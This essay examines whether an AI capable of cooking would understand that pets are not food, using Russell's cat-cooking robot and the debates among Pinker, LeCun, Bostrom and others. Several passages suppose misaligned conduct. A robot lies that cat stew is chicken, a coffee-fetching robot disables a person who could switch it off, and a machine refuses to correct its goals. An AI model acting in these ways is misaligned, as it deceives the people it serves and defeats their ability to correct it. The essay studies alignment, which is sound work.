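# Does the ability to cook bring an understanding that pets are not food? Capability and value understanding in AI systems

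## The robot, the empty fridge and the cat

Value alignment is the problem of building machines whose choices favour what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), has illustrated it since at least 2015 with a story about a household robot. The robot must feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. An obvious objection is that a machine able to cook a family dinner would already know that the pet is not an ingredient. Leslie (2019) complained along these lines in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* for Nature, writing that it was hard to find any intelligence in such machines.

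For some years people could only argue about this question, not test it. Researchers can now test part of it by questioning language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions. Such a model can write recipes and answer questions about pets. How much these tests settle depends on what the story claims, which varies between tellings more than one might expect.

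### What Russell uses the story to show

*3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), a TED talk filmed that April, gives the fullest version of the story. A parent is late from work, the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. The robot sees the cat and cooks it, and Russell gives the result as a newspaper headline, "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner." The robot has not properly learned the "human value function", a rule that would score any outcome by how much people would like it. It therefore does not understand that "the sentimental value of the cat outweighs the nutritional value of the cat".

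Russell had been telling shorter versions for two years. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview published that April, he mentions the cat when asked about differences in human values. He says a domestic robot has to share "a pretty good cross-section of human values", because ordinary life is full of trade-offs and a machine that misses something obvious to everyone else will do stupid things. His own article of June 2016, Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, contains the line about sentimental and nutritional value almost in its later form. That December, Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, moved the scene to the late 2020s and had the owner ask for a "tasty, high-protein dinner" after forgetting to buy meat. Russell was still using the example in 2021, when he gave the BBC's Reith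 Lectures. UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) announced the final broadcast for 22 December.

A BBC guide to the lectures, *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, uses the cat to show what can go wrong under the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. The main lesson is that people cannot write down everything they care about, and a competent machine may sacrifice something they left out to gain a little more of what they put in. Russell often compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without thinking about his food or his relatives.

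Instructions between people work because the listener fills in what is left unsaid. In Carroll's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gives the example of a passenger who says "take me to the airport." The passenger does not mean at all costs, and a human driver knows when to give up, for instance if an earthquake has brought down the bridge. "Feed the children" has the same unspoken limits.

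A little arithmetic shows why competence does not help here by itself. Let *n* be the nutritional value of a dish and *s* the sentimental value of whatever goes into it. The household would score a dinner at *n* − *s*, and the robot in the story scores it at *n*. Suppose the only alternative is no dinner, which scores zero. The robot then cooks the cat whenever *n* is above zero, while the household would accept this only if *n* were greater than *s*. Better cooking raises *n* and leaves *s* where it was, outside the robot's sum, so for a more skilful cook with this objective the cat scores higher still. (The sum also treats the cat as merely expensive. Many people would say that eating a pet is out of bounds, whatever the price.)

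Russell draws a second, hopeful lesson from the story. In the TED talk, the cat appears among his "reasons for optimism" because one such incident would finish the domestic robot industry, so companies have a strong motive to get human values right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, his short essay for Time, describes the robot as a "lowly domestic robot". Russell is describing a commercial accident with an ordinary appliance, not forecasting that advanced machines will be unable to learn what a pet is. He says in both the talk and the essay that such machines will have an enormous written record of human behaviour to learn from.

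The tellings are less clear about what has gone wrong inside the robot. In most of them it lacks an understanding, because it does "not realize" something or has not "learned" it. But in John Thornhill's Financial Times column on *Human Compatible*, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the robot finds no food, works out the cat's nutritional value and serves it, and Thornhill leaves open what the robot knows about families and cats. One could call these the ignorant robot and the indifferent robot. The difference hardly matters for the kind of machine Russell wants to build, whose only purpose is to realise human preferences. It has to learn those preferences, so it can't pursue the ones it has failed to learn. Russell's remedy is a robot that stays unsure of them and, as Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports, calls a parent to ask first. But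 the difference matters a great deal for a machine with a fixed objective, which might understand the family's feelings very well and still rank dinners by protein. The objection about competent cooks applies to the ignorant robot, and it is much less clear that it applies to the indifferent one.

### Four things inside "able to cook"

The story moves quickly from an empty fridge to a cooked cat, and the robot needs several different things to get there.

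Motor skill is the ability to make the right movements, such as gripping a knife, lifting a pan or catching an animal that is trying to escape. In current robots, this ability usually comes from a robot policy, the learned function that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into movements. An article carried by OODA Loop uses "policy" more loosely to mean a dinner robot's whole plan of action, including accommodating a guest who eats no gluten. Here the word refers only to the learned function.

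Planning means finding a sequence of steps from "the children are hungry" to food on the table. Russell has long insisted that this is a separate problem from movement. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could look perhaps 50 moves ahead, but he told Carroll that 50 commands to a robot's muscles would cover about a tenth of a second. People plan in larger units. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he estimated that travelling to a conference and giving a talk takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, yet the traveller thinks only of booking a flight and finding a taxi. When he spoke to Carroll, machines could already plan at this level, on the scale of a factory's operations for a month, but a human had to supply the large units because machines could not yet invent them.

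The third ingredient is knowledge of norms. A norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a situation, such as not eating the household's pets. A family may eat rabbit on Sunday and keep a rabbit in the garden, so the robot has to recognise that this animal is somebody's pet as well as what species it is. The obvious candidate is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, because a person can show it a photograph of the kitchen and ask which things in it are food. Earlier image recognisers could not answer such questions. In the Carroll interview, Russell gives the example of a system that has learned from millions of photographs to name animals but cannot identify which of them could pick up a suitcase. The wider ability is called value understanding. It means correctly predicting or stating what people would find acceptable,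 so a system can have it and still act badly.

The last of these is the objective, meaning what a system's choices in fact favour, whether a designer wrote it down or training produced it. Another scene from the TED talk shows how the objective differs from knowledge. A tired owner asks for dinner, and the robot replies that people in South Sudan need help more urgently and leaves. The robot isn't missing any facts about hunger, and its values are hardly monstrous, but it gives strangers more weight than its owner expected when he bought it. In an essay for Edge, Russell makes the general point that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine with an accurate model of the world and an excellent method for choosing actions can still make decisions that look idiotic to an ordinary person if its objective is wrong.

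Weakness in either of the first two parts protects the cat, because a clumsy robot never catches it and a robot that cannot plan never thinks of cooking it. The question about norms and objectives therefore becomes pressing only once a machine can really cook. Good planning may also protect the cat by accident. A resourceful robot might order a pizza because it arrives sooner and the children like it. So an observer who sees a robot leave the cat alone on an ordinary evening learns little about which of the four parts was responsible.

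### What it could mean for skill and understanding to be tied

People who say a capable machine would "of course" understand such things may be making one of three claims, and different evidence would count against each.

The strongest connection would be a logical one, meaning that no possible machine could have the skill and lack the understanding. One real exception would refute it. Exceptions are easy to find for simple tasks, such as Conn's example of the Roomba. This robot vacuum cleaner carries out a procedure that its designers expect to work most of the time, but it has no idea that anybody wants a clean floor, and it will smear a kitten's mess across the living room. The dispute is over whether making dinner in a family kitchen is like vacuuming in this respect. The claim can also be made true by definition. If "able to cook" means "able to make dinners that the family would welcome",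 then a robot that serves the cat cannot cook, but this tells us nothing about machines. In his Time essay, Russell describes a similar ambiguity in "intelligent", which for machines has usually meant better at carrying out a purpose that people supply, and for humans also means better at understanding what the purpose really is. To keep the question open, capability here means how reliably a system completes a kind of task, whatever else it knows or aims at.

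A second claim is that the material that teaches a machine to cook also teaches it about pets, even if a machine could perhaps, in principle, have the skill without the understanding. This claim depends on how people build machines at present, and a different method could make it false. Russell gives it some support. He remarks in the TED talk that most of what people write is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it", and he adds in the Edge essay that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. But both remarks are about what a machine could learn, and what a particular cooking robot has learned depends on its own training, which might consist of a large part of the internet or of several thousand recordings of a robot arm moving pans.

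The weakest claim is that capability and value understanding are correlated, with the better existing systems tending to have both. This pattern might come from shared training data. It might equally come from the market, if Russell is right about the incentives, because a company whose robot cooked a cat would stop selling robots, and the surviving products would all look both skilled and considerate. In that case the correlation would reflect a lot of deliberate work by manufacturers, and it would be a poor reason to expect the same of a machine whose makers had skipped that work.

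Each of these claims can also be about value understanding or about the objective. Someone could accept that training on human text reliably produces a model that knows pets are not food, but deny that it reliably produces one that chooses to leave pets alone. Much of the disagreement over the cat seems to come from people switching between these two kinds of claim.

### What the evidence has to settle

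One question is how many norms a robot needs in order to cook. A robot that repeats a single recipe with ingredients laid out on a counter may need none, but one that has to decide for itself what counts as an ingredient may need quite a few. Another question is which everyday norms language models have learned, including those so obvious that people seldom write them down. The cat is a poor test item because Russell's story has been in print for over a decade and may be in a model's training data. It is also an unusually easy case, since hardly anyone disagrees about it. The scenario-writing instructions in *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots, instead specify situations in an ordinary home where "reasonable observers could disagree" about what the robot should do. Results on such contested dilemmas should be interpreted separately from results on plain prohibitions.

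Developers can turn a vision-language model into a robot policy by training it further on recorded movements, but it is unclear how much of the model's knowledge of pets and food still influences how the arm moves. Even if the knowledge survives, someone has to check whether it governs the system's choices when an instruction or a reward conflicts with it, as the need to feed the hungry children does in Russell's kitchen example.

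## The view that a competent cook already knows what not to cook

People tend to make the objection to Russell's story in a single sentence, so the steps below are a reconstruction of the short argument behind it.

1. A robot that cooks for a household has to find its own ingredients.
2. To find ingredients it needs a concept of food, meaning some way of sorting what it meets in the house into things for dinner and everything else.
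3. The concept of food that people use already excludes pets.
4. So a robot that can do the job has the norm against cooking them.

The first step applies only to a robot that has to look around for itself. OODA Loop reports that restaurant robots already make burgers, dosas and stir-fries by repeating the same steps in the same order. Ishika Singh, a doctoral student in computer science, wanted instead to build a robot that could search a fridge and cupboards, choose ingredients for a decent meal and set the table. According to the article, this is difficult because it takes so much common sense and knowledge of the particular kitchen.

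A defender of the argument can add that a robot that would cook the cat would make other mistakes too. An ordinary house contains plenty of things with calories that nobody serves for dinner, such as cat biscuits, birdseed, goldfish and scraps in the bin. A robot that chose ingredients by nutritional content alone would go wrong on most evenings, and its owners would return it long before the fridge was ever empty. A robot with a reputation as a good cook must therefore distinguish food from non-food in roughly the way people do, which clearly rules out the cat.

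The third step is the weak one, because it describes the concept that people use, while the robot needs only a concept good enough for the dinners it has cooked so far. "Whatever is in the fridge or the cupboards" might be good enough for months. That rule excludes the cat only because the cat isn't kept there, and when the fridge and cupboards are empty, the robot has to fall back on something else. People also use "food" in two senses. Someone starving in a besieged city knows that a cat is food in the sense that eating it would keep him alive, and also knows that it is not what one serves to a family. A cook needs the first sense to plan a nourishing meal, but whether real cooking systems also need the second is a factual question about the task.

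The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "has the norm" could refer to the robot's value understanding or to its objective. The premises are all about finding and sorting things, so at most they support the claim about understanding.

Four writers give more general arguments that support the same view. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argue mostly from logic, about what one can coherently call an intelligent machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues from how minds acquire goals, which for a machine is a question about training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues from engineering practice.

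### Understanding an instruction

Pinker's Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, calls the usual stories of AI disaster self-refuting. These stories depend on a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire human brains and yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker considers working out what a speaker means in context to be part of intelligence. He writes that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the maître d' over its head only in a television comedy.

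Hillary Shaw, a lecturer and food research consultant, made a similar joke about housework in a letter to Times Higher Education. A man's list of chores for his robot includes getting four chickens ready for dinner, dusting the dining room, laying the table, turning on the radiators and feeding the cat. He comes home to find four chickens in clothes sitting in a room covered with two inches of dust. The table is in pieces on the floor with the radiators on top of it. The cat is safe only because he never said to whom she should be fed. This robot can't do the job, so it would be hard to describe it as a capable housekeeper with unusual values.

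*Fetch The Coffee!*, an online essay, develops this into the closest published parallel to the argument about the cook. It responds to another of Russell's examples, in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee disables a person who might switch it off. *Fetch The Coffee!* describes two kinds of robot that this might be. The "Javan Roomba" is a cup holder on wheels whose programmers have settled in advance nearly every question about what fetching coffee involves, leaving perhaps one or two, such as how close is close enough, to training. The "Promethean Servant" can carry out requests for which nobody specifically trained it, so it has to settle those questions for itself. It must work out whose coffee to fetch, how much is enough (about 275 millilitres, unless the context suggests otherwise), and whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills, travel by way of Timbuktu, or download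 a photograph of a cup of coffee to save its battery. The sceptic has to believe that the servant gets all of these right from general principles, yet concludes from the same principles that the errand is still a success if somebody dies in the course of it.

The essay's writer thinks it may be hard to build a generally intelligent machine that doesn't develop at least some safeguards on its own, because intended and unintended behaviour would have to come from the same principles. A theory that the machine is right about nearly everything but wrong about killing is more complicated than a theory that it is right about everything, so it should have somewhat less credibility. By the same reasoning, a robot that can work out who is eating, which child is allergic to nuts and whether raw flour counts as dinner would probably also work out that the cat is not food.

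The essay also argues, with some justification, that Russell's example makes readers picture two machines at once. His proof concerns a small mathematical model in which killing a person is just a button, while words like "coffee" suggest a servant who understands English. The same objection applies to the sum that scores dinners by nutrition alone, because a machine for which the cat is only a number *n* is much simpler than one that can search a house for ingredients.

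Commenters on the essay replied that the servant fetches coffee only as a step towards some higher objective, such as satisfying requests, so its good sense about coffee is weak evidence about what it will do for that objective. One of them imagined the servant explaining its coffee plans upstairs while, in the basement, it engineers a new race of beings that constantly make easy requests. The scenario is far-fetched, but it illustrates that an ability to interpret instructions protects the cat only if the robot's objective is to do what the instructions mean. Russell expects this ability to come fairly early. In his Scientific American article, he says that algorithms able to understand the record of human behaviour would be much easier to design than superintelligent machines.

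### Many goals and one ranking

Pinker also argues in Popular Science that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is "not an add-on to intelligence". He made the same point to Russell in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits* (2020). Pinker said that even stupid artefacts have more than one goal. For example, a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. A machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would, he argued, be "self-evidently unintelligent".

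Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because a machine's goals add up to a single ranking of possible futures. The question is whether that ranking matches the one people would give.

Some invented scores show what he means. Suppose the robot weighs nutrition, cost and trouble. The cat gets 6 for nutrition, 0 for cost because it is already in the house, and −4 for trouble, for a total of 2. A pizza gets 4, −3 and 0, for a total of 1. The robot balances these three conflicting goals correctly and cooks the cat. If the list included sentimental value and the cat scored −50 for it, the pizza would win easily, but no amount of skill at weighing the first three goals would add sentimental value to the list.

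Russell's example of a missing goal was the colour of the sky. Nobody includes it in a list of human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be very upset if the sky turned orange with pink stripes. He added that a powerful optimiser typically pushes whatever its designers left out to an extreme value, because doing so frees resources for the goals they included.

He also accused Pinker of using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish, which removes the problem by definition. Loosemore makes the reverse accusation. He complains that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, replaced the word's ordinary meaning with a formal one that allows people to call a fanatical optimiser intelligent. Neither complaint does much to settle what a cooking robot would do, because a machine that plans and shops brilliantly and then cooks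 the cat does the same damage whether or not people call it intelligent.

Pinker also makes a large concession by separating intelligence from goals. He wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and he told Russell that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". He uses this to argue that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, it need not feel affection for cats either. Pinker can still argue that a capable machine would understand what the parent meant, but he needs a further reason to think that its designers would have made it care. For that, he turns to ordinary engineering.

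### Loosemore on doubting one's own conclusions

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore tries to get the whole result from logic. He argues against the idea of a machine whose makers told it to maximise human happiness and which therefore puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Bill Hibbard had objected in 2006 to a similar story, in which a machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, because it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore wants to show that such a machine is incoherent as well as implausible.

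Loosemore argues that any capable machine would know that its conclusions are sometimes wrong. Its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its knowledge may need revising, its probabilities contain errors, and its engineers may still be changing the way it reasons. Because its time is limited, it also has to cut searches short, and the answer can depend on where it stopped. In the disaster stories, though, once the machine has concluded that happiness requires a dopamine drip, nothing can make it reconsider, not even horrified protests from the people who built it. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that accepted the doctrine while knowing these facts about itself would contain a contradiction, and he does not believe that a coherent intelligence could tolerate it.

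In the story, a kitchen robot concludes that the cat is the best available dinner, and the children start screaming. A robot that uses context everywhere else, such as when it infers from a child's face that the soup is too hot, should treat the screams as evidence that its reasoning about dinner has gone wrong. The story is plausible only if the robot does not care about that evidence.

Loosemore blames a picture of how machines think that he calls "Canonical Logical AI". In such a machine, each symbol stands for a definite thing, rules of logic combine the symbols into statements, and the goal is another statement, with a formula that scores possible states of the world. One bad statement about the goal can then spoil everything. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which a great many small units, most of them meaningless on their own, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy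 as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's values would work the same way. It would decide against cooking the cat because the animal has a name, sleeps on a child's bed, has its own food in the cupboard and has never appeared in a recipe, rather than because of any single rule. It would reach the same answer if any one of these facts were missing. Loosemore counts about seven billion people as working examples of swarm relaxation, and no example of a general intelligence of the logical kind.

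Loosemore also predicts that a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself on the safer pattern. This prediction is the least convincing part of the paper because it assumes that the machine already wants to be the kind of system he approves of.

A problem with the main argument is that it treats a goal as a conclusion. A robot that scores dinners by nutrition can be uncertain about how much protein is in a cat, whether the shape on the sofa is a cat and whether the children will eat what it serves. None of this gives it a reason to doubt the scoring, which isn't a description of anything. When the children scream, it learns that they object, but its objective ignores this. The writer Rob Bensinger's reply to Loosemore relies on this difference between goals and conclusions. Loosemore's argument does work against a machine whose objective is whatever its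 makers intended, because "they wanted the drip" is then a belief, and their protests show that it is false. The incoherence he identified is therefore real, but only in machines that are already trying to do what people mean.

The weak constraints make a machine robust when one rule is missing, but a strong enough opposing consideration, such as the need to feed hungry children, can outweigh any of them. A family that considers eating the cat out of the question would presumably want something firmer. A machine will also lack any constraint that depends on something it hasn't learned, such as what a pet's name signifies.

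### Whether goals come with the rest of the mind

Mitchell doubts that engineers could insert goals into an intelligent machine at all. Her December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, disputes the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. In most discussions, she says, the imagined machine surpasses people at every mental task, yet lacks common sense and has no purpose until somebody gives it one. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that intelligence could work like this. In people, intelligence is closely connected to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular social setting, and she thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

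Unlike the other versions, this version of the argument about the cook includes a mechanism. The same upbringing that teaches a child to cook also teaches the child that pets are not food. Mitchell also holds that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. If serious cooking requires humanlike concepts too, a capable cook would already meet that prerequisite.

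Mitchell's evidence comes almost entirely from humans, however, and Pinker has answered a similar argument well. People who fear that a clever machine will want power point out that cleverness and the urge to dominate go together in humans. He replies that natural selection happened to produce both in one species. The same might be true of cleverness and kindness to pets. A developer who trains a robot on kitchen recordings, or on a reward for clean plates, has not given it an upbringing in Mitchell's sense, and she gives no reason in her column why such a robot could not cook quite well.

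One of Mitchell's anecdotes illustrates the risk. A programmer connected a Roomba to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, hoping it would stop hitting the furniture. The Roomba learned to drive backwards. Mitchell would no doubt say that it had no concept of furniture, or of anything else, and that a generally intelligent machine would be different. A cooking robot might fall anywhere between the Roomba and such a machine. She was also judging the machines of 2022, when she wrote that large language models could not tell truth from falsehood.

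Even if she is right, an upbringing does not guarantee good values, since some children learn cruelty at home. If a machine's goals grow along with the rest of its intelligence and engineers cannot easily insert them, bad goals may be hard to replace too.

### What competent designers would build

LeCun argues that designers will build safeguards into a machine's objective, so his argument does not depend on any link between intelligence and values. He made it in 2019 in an exchange on Facebook, where he then worked. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces much of that exchange. He wrote that Russell's dangerous robots belong to a fantasy world in which people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Manufacturers fit brakes because a car without them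 would kill people, and in the same way designers would include safeguard terms in the objective from the start. They would also have a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong. He compared this with how education shapes the behaviour of children and law shapes the behaviour of companies. He thought machines should be easier to manage than children or companies because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

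Russell replied that companies were already putting wrong objectives into powerful systems. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as an example of an objective that people could change. Russell asked why it had stopped, and answered that clicks had been the wrong objective. (When he retold the exchange to Pinker the following year, he said LeCun had given that answer.) The case partly supports both men. Facebook did correct the objective, as LeCun said a competent organisation would, but only after using the old one on a very large number of people. A household robot corrected in the same way would be fixed only after it had cooked a cat.

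LeCun also proposed making part of the objective trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting its code. For the cook, this part might be a learned judge that scores proposed dinners by how acceptable the family would find them. Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural network researcher, who was moderating the discussion, liked the idea but pointed out that such learned judges tend to be biased. When a network optimises its output against a fixed judge, it tends to settle on a single kind of output that the judge scores highly. A robot searching hard for high-scoring dinners might similarly find one that the judge overrates.

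Testing would catch some of these errors, and Pinker relies on it heavily. Russell's counterexample was the Pentium chip, which Intel sold with a fault in its arithmetic circuitry despite testing it on billions of examples. A kitchen allows many more combinations of people, objects and requests than an arithmetic circuit does, and a manufacturer's trials may not include an empty fridge, hungry children and a cat within reach unless somebody thinks of that combination.

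The cat is an unusually good example for LeCun because somebody has already thought of the danger to it. Russell's IEEE Spectrum article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* warns about wrong objectives in machines that operate "on a global scale with superhuman capabilities", where people cannot anticipate the harm. One kitchen robot is neither global nor superhuman, and harm to a pet is among the easiest household accidents to anticipate. LeCun's case is weaker for harms that nobody has listed and for firms in a hurry. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, raised both points, writing that there are too many caveats to add one by one and that commercial pressure pushes people to sell AI before it is safe enough.

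How much these weaknesses matter depends on how often designers fail, and the thread contains few estimates. Bengio suggested that LeCun might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving value alignment, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk with humanity's survival. TurnTrout later argued in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have been debating probabilities, given their beliefs about which objectives machines were likely to have. LeCun's confidence seems reasonable for a domestic robot, because the stakes are lower and the maker can learn from mistakes.

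His argument supports the original objection less than it first appears to, though. Like Russell's point about commercial incentives, it attributes the cat's safety to the manufacturers' efforts. Pinker's car example has the same implication, since somebody has to fit the brakes. If LeCun is right, Russell's robot is an unlikely product, but a machine could still be an excellent cook without having learned from cooking that the cat is not food.

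## The view that knowing a norm is not the same as following it

Suppose that a household robot has learned about pets, from cooking or some other source. It can predict that cooking the cat would make the children cry and lead the parent to complain to the manufacturer. Defenders of Russell's story reply that the robot may still cook the cat, because being able to predict what upsets people does not by itself give a machine a reason to avoid it. Nick Bostrom stated the general principle behind this reply, and Rob Bensinger applied it to machines that understand what their makers want.

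### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell disputes, is the claim that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. If so, a brilliant machine could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

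Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, which is separate from judging whether the end is worth pursuing. A robot that correctly predicts the family's reaction to cat stew is intelligent in this sense, whether or not the predicted reaction affects what it cooks.

Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, believing "the family would hate this" stops the robot only if it also has some desire that the family's hatred would frustrate. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps some beliefs do motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could still override them. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs, or might work so differently from a person that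 it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. The point about overriding matters most for the robot cook, which could give some weight to the family's horror but more to the children's hunger.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan very well for the future he prefers.

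The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to the example of the cat, because "a hot meal, soon" is a simple goal, and pursuing it doesn't make a system less intelligent. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as theoretical models too impractical to build and as physically possible machines.

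If these arguments succeed, it is logically possible for a machine to cook superbly and treat the pet as an ingredient, but such a machine may still be unlikely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always sorted because of how the factory makes it. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing. The thesis also does not imply that the goals of real machines will be random. Bostrom lists several ways to predict those goals, including knowing what the designers want and how competent they are. LeCun's confidence in manufacturers is a prediction of this kind, so he could accept the thesis and still expect the cat to be safe.

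Bostrom writes that it would be easier to create a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This may well be true when a programmer has to write the goal in code. But it does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, and it could be false for other ways of building machines.

### Understanding that arrives too late

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants a future machine to promote human happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome so that the machine can choose the action with the highest expected score. A utility function that seems to capture happiness might give its highest score to a world in which everyone has electrodes in the pleasure centres of the brain.

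Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine told to make people happy might realise that it is doing so in a way nobody meant. But its final goal, he writes, is to make people happy, "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". The indifferent robot is in the same position, since it understands the family and cooks the cat anyway.

Bensinger had made a similar argument in 2013, in his reply to Loosemore, who thought such a machine incoherent. Bensinger argues that a superintelligence could understand a wish and be able to grant it, but not try to. He imagines a man who wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finds himself sitting in a heap of ashes. The man wrongly concludes that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and would hate him only if somebody had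 built the hatred in.

Bensinger argues that telling a machine to do what people mean does not solve the problem, because programmers have to give the instruction before the machine can understand it. He assumes that they write a fairly simple first version, which then improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. They cannot precisely define "do what we mean" for that first version, so they write down a criterion that they hope will pick out the right thing. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the machine develops the wrong goals, and by the time it is intelligent enough to explain the mistake, its goals give it no reason to correct it. Telling the machine to become good later has the same problem, because someone must first write down what counts as good.

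A machine that clever could presumably rewrite its own goals. Bostrom argued in 2012 that it would usually have a reason not to, because it would judge the change by the goals it has now. A robot that values only prompt dinners can foresee that if it also valued the family's feelings, it would sometimes serve dinner later, which would be worse by its current goals. He allows for exceptions, such as when others can inspect an agent's goals and reward it for having better ones. If owners could inspect robots' goals and return the robots with bad ones, even this robot might have a reason to acquire some concern for cats.

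Bensinger also points out that skill gets more correction than values do. A machine that reasons badly about the world soon runs into problems, but nothing comparable happens to a machine that reasons well in pursuit of slightly wrong values. For example, a kitchen robot that burns onions gets a poor result every time, while one that gives no weight to pets may cook for ten years without this mattering.

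### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, the fridge is empty and the robot can either make cat stew or order a delivery. Stew scores 10 as a prompt meal, while a delivery takes longer and scores 7. The robot predicts with probability *p* that the stew will horrify the family, and its objective subtracts *w* points if that happens, so the stew's expected score is 10 − *pw*. The objective sets *w*, and the robot's understanding of the family's values determines *p*. Because the stew really would horrify this family, a robot that understands them better has a *p* closer to 1.

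| Weight on horror (*w*) | Stew when *p* = 0.5 | Stew when *p* = 0.99 | Delivery | What the robot does as *p* rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | Cooks the cat at both values |
| 2 | 9 | 8.02 | 7 | Cooks the cat at both values |
| 4 | 8 | 6.04 | 7 | Switches from stew to delivery |
| 100 | −40 | −89 | 7 | Orders delivery at both values |

When the objective gives the norm no weight (*w* = 0), raising *p* never changes the robot's choice. It cooks the cat even if it is certain that the family would be horrified. When *w* is 4, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the stew's score from 8 to 6.04, and the robot orders a delivery instead. People who expect a more intelligent cook to spare the cat seem to have this second robot in mind. They are right that better understanding helps in its case, but it helps only because the objective already gives the norm weight.

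In the row with a weight of 2, the robot cares about horror but cooks the cat anyway, because the stew still scores 8 even when the robot is certain it will cause horror. Knowledge can change the choice only if the weight is more than 3, the difference between the two dinners' scores. With a weight of 100, a suspicion of just over 3% is enough, so the robot would spare the cat while knowing very little about families.

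The sum leaves out one way knowledge could protect the cat even when *w* is 0. Suppose the 10 points count only if somebody eats the stew, and that horrified people won't eat it. At *p* = 0.99, an honest robot can then expect only 0.1 points from the stew, so it orders a delivery even though it doesn't care about anyone's feelings. But a robot willing to lie might say the stew is chicken. If the lie works nine times in ten, the stew is worth 9 points and the robot cooks the cat. Understanding the family better also helps such a robot predict which lies they will believe.

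### A robot that does not know the weight

Russell told Carroll that there is "no such magic connection" between skill at making decisions and benefit to humans, so designers have to build the connection in. He asked why a clever machine would otherwise choose to benefit humans in particular, when Antarctic krill are far more numerous.

Russell's remedy is a robot that stays unsure of people's preferences. For this robot, *w* now stands for a fact about the people in the house that it has to find out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls such uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial AI systems.

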